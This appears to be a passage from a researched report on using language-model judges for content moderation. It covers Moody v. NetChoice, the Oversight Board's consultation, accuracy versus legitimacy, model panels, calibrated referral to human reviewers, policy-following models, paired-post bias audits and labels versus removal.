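Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court applied to social media the reasoning of earlier rulings that protected a newspaper's choice of what to print and a parade organiser's choice of who may march. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes expressive choices when it builds a feed from other people's posts and leaves out those that break its standards. A state may not override those choices to create what it considers a better balance of views.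 The Court still sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered.

Justice Barrett joined the majority and wrote a separate concurrence, which does not bind other courts. She had no doubt that the First Amendment protects people's decision to remove posts on some subject, even if they build an algorithm that does most of the deleting. But if a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content, and a language model works out what is hateful, she asked whether any human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice.

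Her question is closely related to belief-aligned enforcement. A company that writes a detailed policy, and has a judge that follows it, can plausibly call the verdicts its own. If the company gives only a one-word instruction, the model's beliefs mostly determine the verdicts. A company whose judge ignores its detailed policy is also in an awkward position, because the policy no longer describes what the company removes.

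A platform can reasonably argue that it makes a choice when it tests several models, learns how each judges hateful posts and picks one, much as a newspaper editor chooses a columnist without choosing each sentence. This argument is weaker if the company never ran the tests. If courts did reduce the protection for AI verdicts, users would gain no new rights directly, but states would have more room to regulate moderation, including to impose their own leanings on it.

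### The Oversight Board's consultation

The Oversight Board (2024) warned that automation amplifies human error and that algorithms can favor one side of an ideological divide. After Meta announced its new systems in March 2026, the Board's co-chairs wrote that they were concerned about language models "effectively deciding what speech should stay on platforms" without human rights necessarily at the core of those decisions (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They called for regular audits of actual performance and asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

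The Oversight Board then consulted the public on principles for using language models in moderation. Submissions raised concerns besides excessive removal. In October 2026, CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, told the Board that harmful posts can look harmless without context, and asked for consistent enforcement regardless of an account's follower count. If a rule addressed CyberWell's concern by making AI judges quicker to infer hostile meaning, it could increase the wrongful removals that the co-chairs want to reduce.

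As of early December 2026, the Board does not appear to have published conclusions from the consultation. Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta. Meta must also respond to its policy recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them, and other companies don't have to respond.

### Whether accuracy is the right standard

Most of the evidence so far measures how often an AI judge is right. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues that platforms should aim mainly for legitimacy rather than accuracy. By legitimacy, Huang means both that the exercise of power can be justified and that people accept it, so the term is broader than the public acceptance that surveys measure.

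An accuracy score needs a right answer for every post, and sometimes there isn't one. Even human judges with ample time disagree. Of 43 free speech cases that the US Supreme Court decided over 20 years, 26 had dissenting opinions. Imposing a single standard of correctness on a global platform would also suppress reasonable differences in values.

Huang therefore separates easy cases from hard ones. Easy cases have clear answers, and there a platform should be accurate, fast and transparent. A case can be hard for several reasons:

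- The facts or context are missing. An American may take "Cheesehead" as a friendly name for a Green Bay Packers fan, and a Dutch reader may take it as an old wartime slur.
- The rule is vague. Meta once removed a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels under a ban on "praise" or "support" that it had not explained with examples.
- Two rules conflict. Facebook removed the photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam under its rule on child nudity, then restored it for its historical importance.
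- The wording of a rule works against its purpose or against a higher principle.

Huang argues that in hard cases a platform earns legitimacy by giving good reasons and letting users take part, for instance through comments and appeals. In Huang's view, language models would be most useful for sorting hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, gathering context for human reviewers and helping users participate. Huang adds that their speed and cost make them less attractive for easy cases, but a verdict can now cost about a cent, which weakens this objection somewhat.

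These tasks also depend on accuracy. A model has to judge which cases are easy, and one with a strong belief will tend to treat a disputed case as easy. For example, a model with a strong belief that COVID-19 had an animal origin might never send a post about a laboratory leak to a human reviewer. Explanations are no safer, because a fluent one could make a biased verdict look legitimate. In the persuasiveness experiments, judges often observed correctly that a text lacked evidence but still gave it a high score.

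Better procedures may not make people more willing to accept moderation decisions. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, people judged decisions largely by whether they agreed with them. Huang could answer that people may be wrong to care so much about the outcome, and that they are still owed a fair process.

Huang's argument is stronger against accuracy pooled across groups than against accuracy in general. Huang would still worry about a system that was right 99.99% of the time if its few errors fell mostly on minorities, and wants platforms to ask who bears the mistakes. To find out, platforms would have to compare verdicts with the right answers for each group, at least where right answers exist.

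### Panels of different models

A platform can have several models judge the same content and take the majority verdict. Researchers call such panels juries. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* lists them among the methods for reducing a single judge's bias, but notes that none of these methods tests whether a verdict stays the same when the policy is reworded.

How much a panel helps depends on why its members make mistakes. In an example with invented numbers, each of three judges gets 5% of posts wrong. All three are wrong on 2% of posts because they share a mistaken belief, and their other errors are random and independent.

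| Source of error | One judge | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Shared belief | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Noise | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Total | 5.0% | 2.3% |

The panel removes nine-tenths of the random errors but doesn't reduce the errors caused by a belief its judges share. Accuracy rises from 95% to 97.7%, which a platform might take as proof that the judge has become fairer.

A panel of models can outvote a belief that only one member holds, but the evidence suggests that models share many beliefs. All 15 models in the persuasiveness experiment scored texts they agreed with higher than texts making the opposite claims. In the HateCheck test, four models made the same mistakes far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Models from different countries and developers may differ more on some political subjects, but nobody appears to have published a test of a panel on paired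 posts under a platform's policy.

A panel of three equally priced judges costs three times as much as one judge. A platform could save money by using the panel only for posts near the threshold, but it would then miss the first judge's confident mistakes. Running one model three times costs as much as the panel and can reduce only the random variation in its answers.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

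Sending a post to human reviewers when the AI judge is unsure works only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. *Safety-Flag* (2026) is a benchmark for the reliability and calibration of AI moderators.

A method called Trust or Escalate mathematically guarantees a minimum rate of agreement with human labels, which the platform chooses. Tests on labelled examples determine how confident the judge must be to decide alone, and below that level it abstains. The guarantee covers average agreement, so the judge could meet the target while making most of its mistakes against one side. The guarantee also depends on the labels being sound and on new posts resembling the examples.

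Referral deals well with noise, because a model that gives inconsistent verdicts will often report low confidence, but it may report high confidence when its errors are caused by belief. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that all of their hate speech models were overconfident. In fact-checking tests by Sun and colleagues, accurate evidence corrected DeepSeek-v3's confident errors much less often than its unsure ones. A referral system would fail to refer many of those confident errors.

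A platform can partly fix this by also sending people a random sample of confident verdicts. If 1% of confident verdicts were wrong, a review of 2,000 would find about 20 errors. The review corrects very few verdicts, but it shows how often the judge is confidently wrong and on which subjects. Reviewers should label each post before they see the verdict, or they may simply agree with it. The platform can also send people all posts on certain subjects, such as candidates during an election, however confident the judge is.

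The expense is paying human reviewers, and platforms adopted AI judges partly to replace them. Reviewers also have political leanings, so a panel of people with different views is a better check on the influence of beliefs than a single person.

### Models trained to follow a supplied policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models judge content by whatever policy a platform supplies, and the platform can run them on its own computers. They are meant to reduce the model developer's influence over the verdict, which makes them the most direct remedy for an AI judge that applies its own sense of harm instead of the platform's policy.

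There is some evidence that training can make a judge rely less on its own beliefs. Fact-checkers that Wang and Stevenson trained on counterfactual evidence came to rely more on the evidence supplied, but telling a judge in the prompt to set aside its beliefs often failed. Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with neutral labels took almost no effort and improved results in most comparisons, but made them much worse in one.

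A model designed to accept any policy may not follow the one it is given. Shieldstral, like gpt-oss-safeguard, accepts any policy, yet it flagged far too many posts in the Bluesky tests. No independent test of gpt-oss-safeguard under rules that contradict ordinary safety norms appears to have been published. OpenAI reported that classifiers trained on many thousands of examples could still outperform it, but that comparison measured accuracy, not how well the model adapts to different policies.

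A platform that wants to test such a model should use policies that call for unusual verdicts and check each criterion separately, because ordinary scores can be misleading. The four models tested by Zhang and colleagues all had high accuracy on ToxicChat's original labels, but on the same collection they rarely got both verdicts right when two criteria called for different verdicts.

Training a judge costs far more than editing a prompt, but a developer can do it once for many platforms. Each platform still has to write a clear policy and retest the judge whenever the policy or the model changes. Even if the judge followed the policy perfectly, its beliefs would still affect decisions that the policy doesn't settle. If the policy forbids false claims about an election without listing the facts, for example, the judge has to rely on its own beliefs about what is true.

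### Audits with paired posts

Panels and referral are meant to improve verdicts. An audit measures whether the AI judge's beliefs affect its verdicts by using pairs of posts that differ only in the position they take.

Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 pairs of posts about disputed political questions. The auditor first asks the model which post in each pair it agrees with, without giving it any policy. The model then applies the platform's policy to all 2,000 posts, and in 60 pairs it removes one post but not the other. If noise were the only cause, it would remove the post it disagreed with in about 30 of those pairs. If it does so in 45, chance is a poor explanation, because 60 tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven less than once in a thousand tries. Such a split suggests that the model's beliefs affect its verdicts, whereas the total number of differences mostly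 measures inconsistency.

Running each post through the judge five times would further separate the two. The 10,000 verdicts would cost about $100, at a cent each. Most of the money would go to writing the pairs and having people with different views confirm that both posts deserve the same verdict under the policy. If they can't agree, the auditor should drop the pair.

Researchers have shown that the method can find faults that an overall accuracy score doesn't show. In the HateCheck test, which works on the same principle, one very accurate model missed noticeably more hate speech when the target was women. No large platform appears to have published this kind of audit for political viewpoints.

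Paired posts tend to be tidier than real ones, so a judge might pass the test and still misread one side's slang or irony. An auditor should also compare error rates on real posts, which requires the platform's cooperation. Some pairs should stay secret, because a developer could train a model to pass any that became public. The results would fit in a Judge Card, the reporting form described earlier.

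A platform can use an audit to find out which AI judge to avoid, which subjects to send to people and whether an attempted fix has worked. An audit is the only safeguard described here that is designed to distinguish the effect of a judge's beliefs from random error, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts.

### Labels in place of removal

A platform can also limit the harm of a wrong verdict by labeling a post instead of removing it, as X does with Community Notes. Readers can then judge the post for themselves, so the label may not change what they do.

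In *Robust Content Moderation*, Kominers and Shapiro (2026) model moderation mathematically. A sender who knows, or claims to know, something about the world sends a message. A moderator may block, flag or alter it, and a receiver then chooses how to act. Kominers and Shapiro call a change in the outcome "robust" if the receiver can't undo it by responding differently. They conclude that the moderator can make such a change only by removing information, so that nobody could reconstruct the original message from what the receiver gets.

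A "false" label doesn't do this, because the original claim is still there. A reader who thinks the platform attaches such labels at random, or for political reasons unrelated to truth, learns nothing about the claim from the label, so the sensible response is to ignore it and act as if the post had no label. This is true even if the platform labels only false claims, because the reader doesn't believe that it does.

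Removing instructions for building a bomb can work even when readers distrust the platform, because readers who don't know how to build one can't work it out just by being distrustful. But if the same information also helps people make fertiliser, removing it prevents that use too.

Surprisingly, even blocking a baseless claim about vaccine safety fails the test of robustness. The claim contains no information about whether the vaccine is safe, so there is none to remove, and a determined reader could still act exactly as the claim would have led them to. In practice, many people who never see the claim will get vaccinated. The theorem concerns what a moderator can guarantee no matter what readers do, and it doesn't predict what most of them will do.

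Experiments on labels are more encouraging than the theorem might suggest. In the large American study described earlier, warning labels from fact-checkers reduced the sharing of false headlines even among people with little trust in fact-checkers. Kominers and Shapiro also accept that a moderator can make better outcomes possible by adding information, if readers trust it to know something that no sender could tell them. A label with new evidence is therefore more useful than a bare "false". (Kominers is a research partner at a16z crypto, which invests in social media platforms and reviewed a draft of the paper for compliance.)

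The theorem also describes the harm an AI judge's errors can do. When a judge wrongly removes an accurate report, readers who have no other source lose the information, however sceptical they are of the platform. If the judge wrongly labels the report instead, they can still read it and follow its sources, but many won't, because people often believe a wrong verdict, as He and colleagues found in their chatbot experiments.

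With labels, therefore, the AI judge's beliefs and random errors still affect its verdicts, but each mistake is easier to recover from. Labels take little effort to add, but leaving a dangerous post visible can do great harm. They suit disputed claims about the origin of a virus better than a recipe for drinking bleach, because a reader who ignores the label on the recipe may be poisoned.
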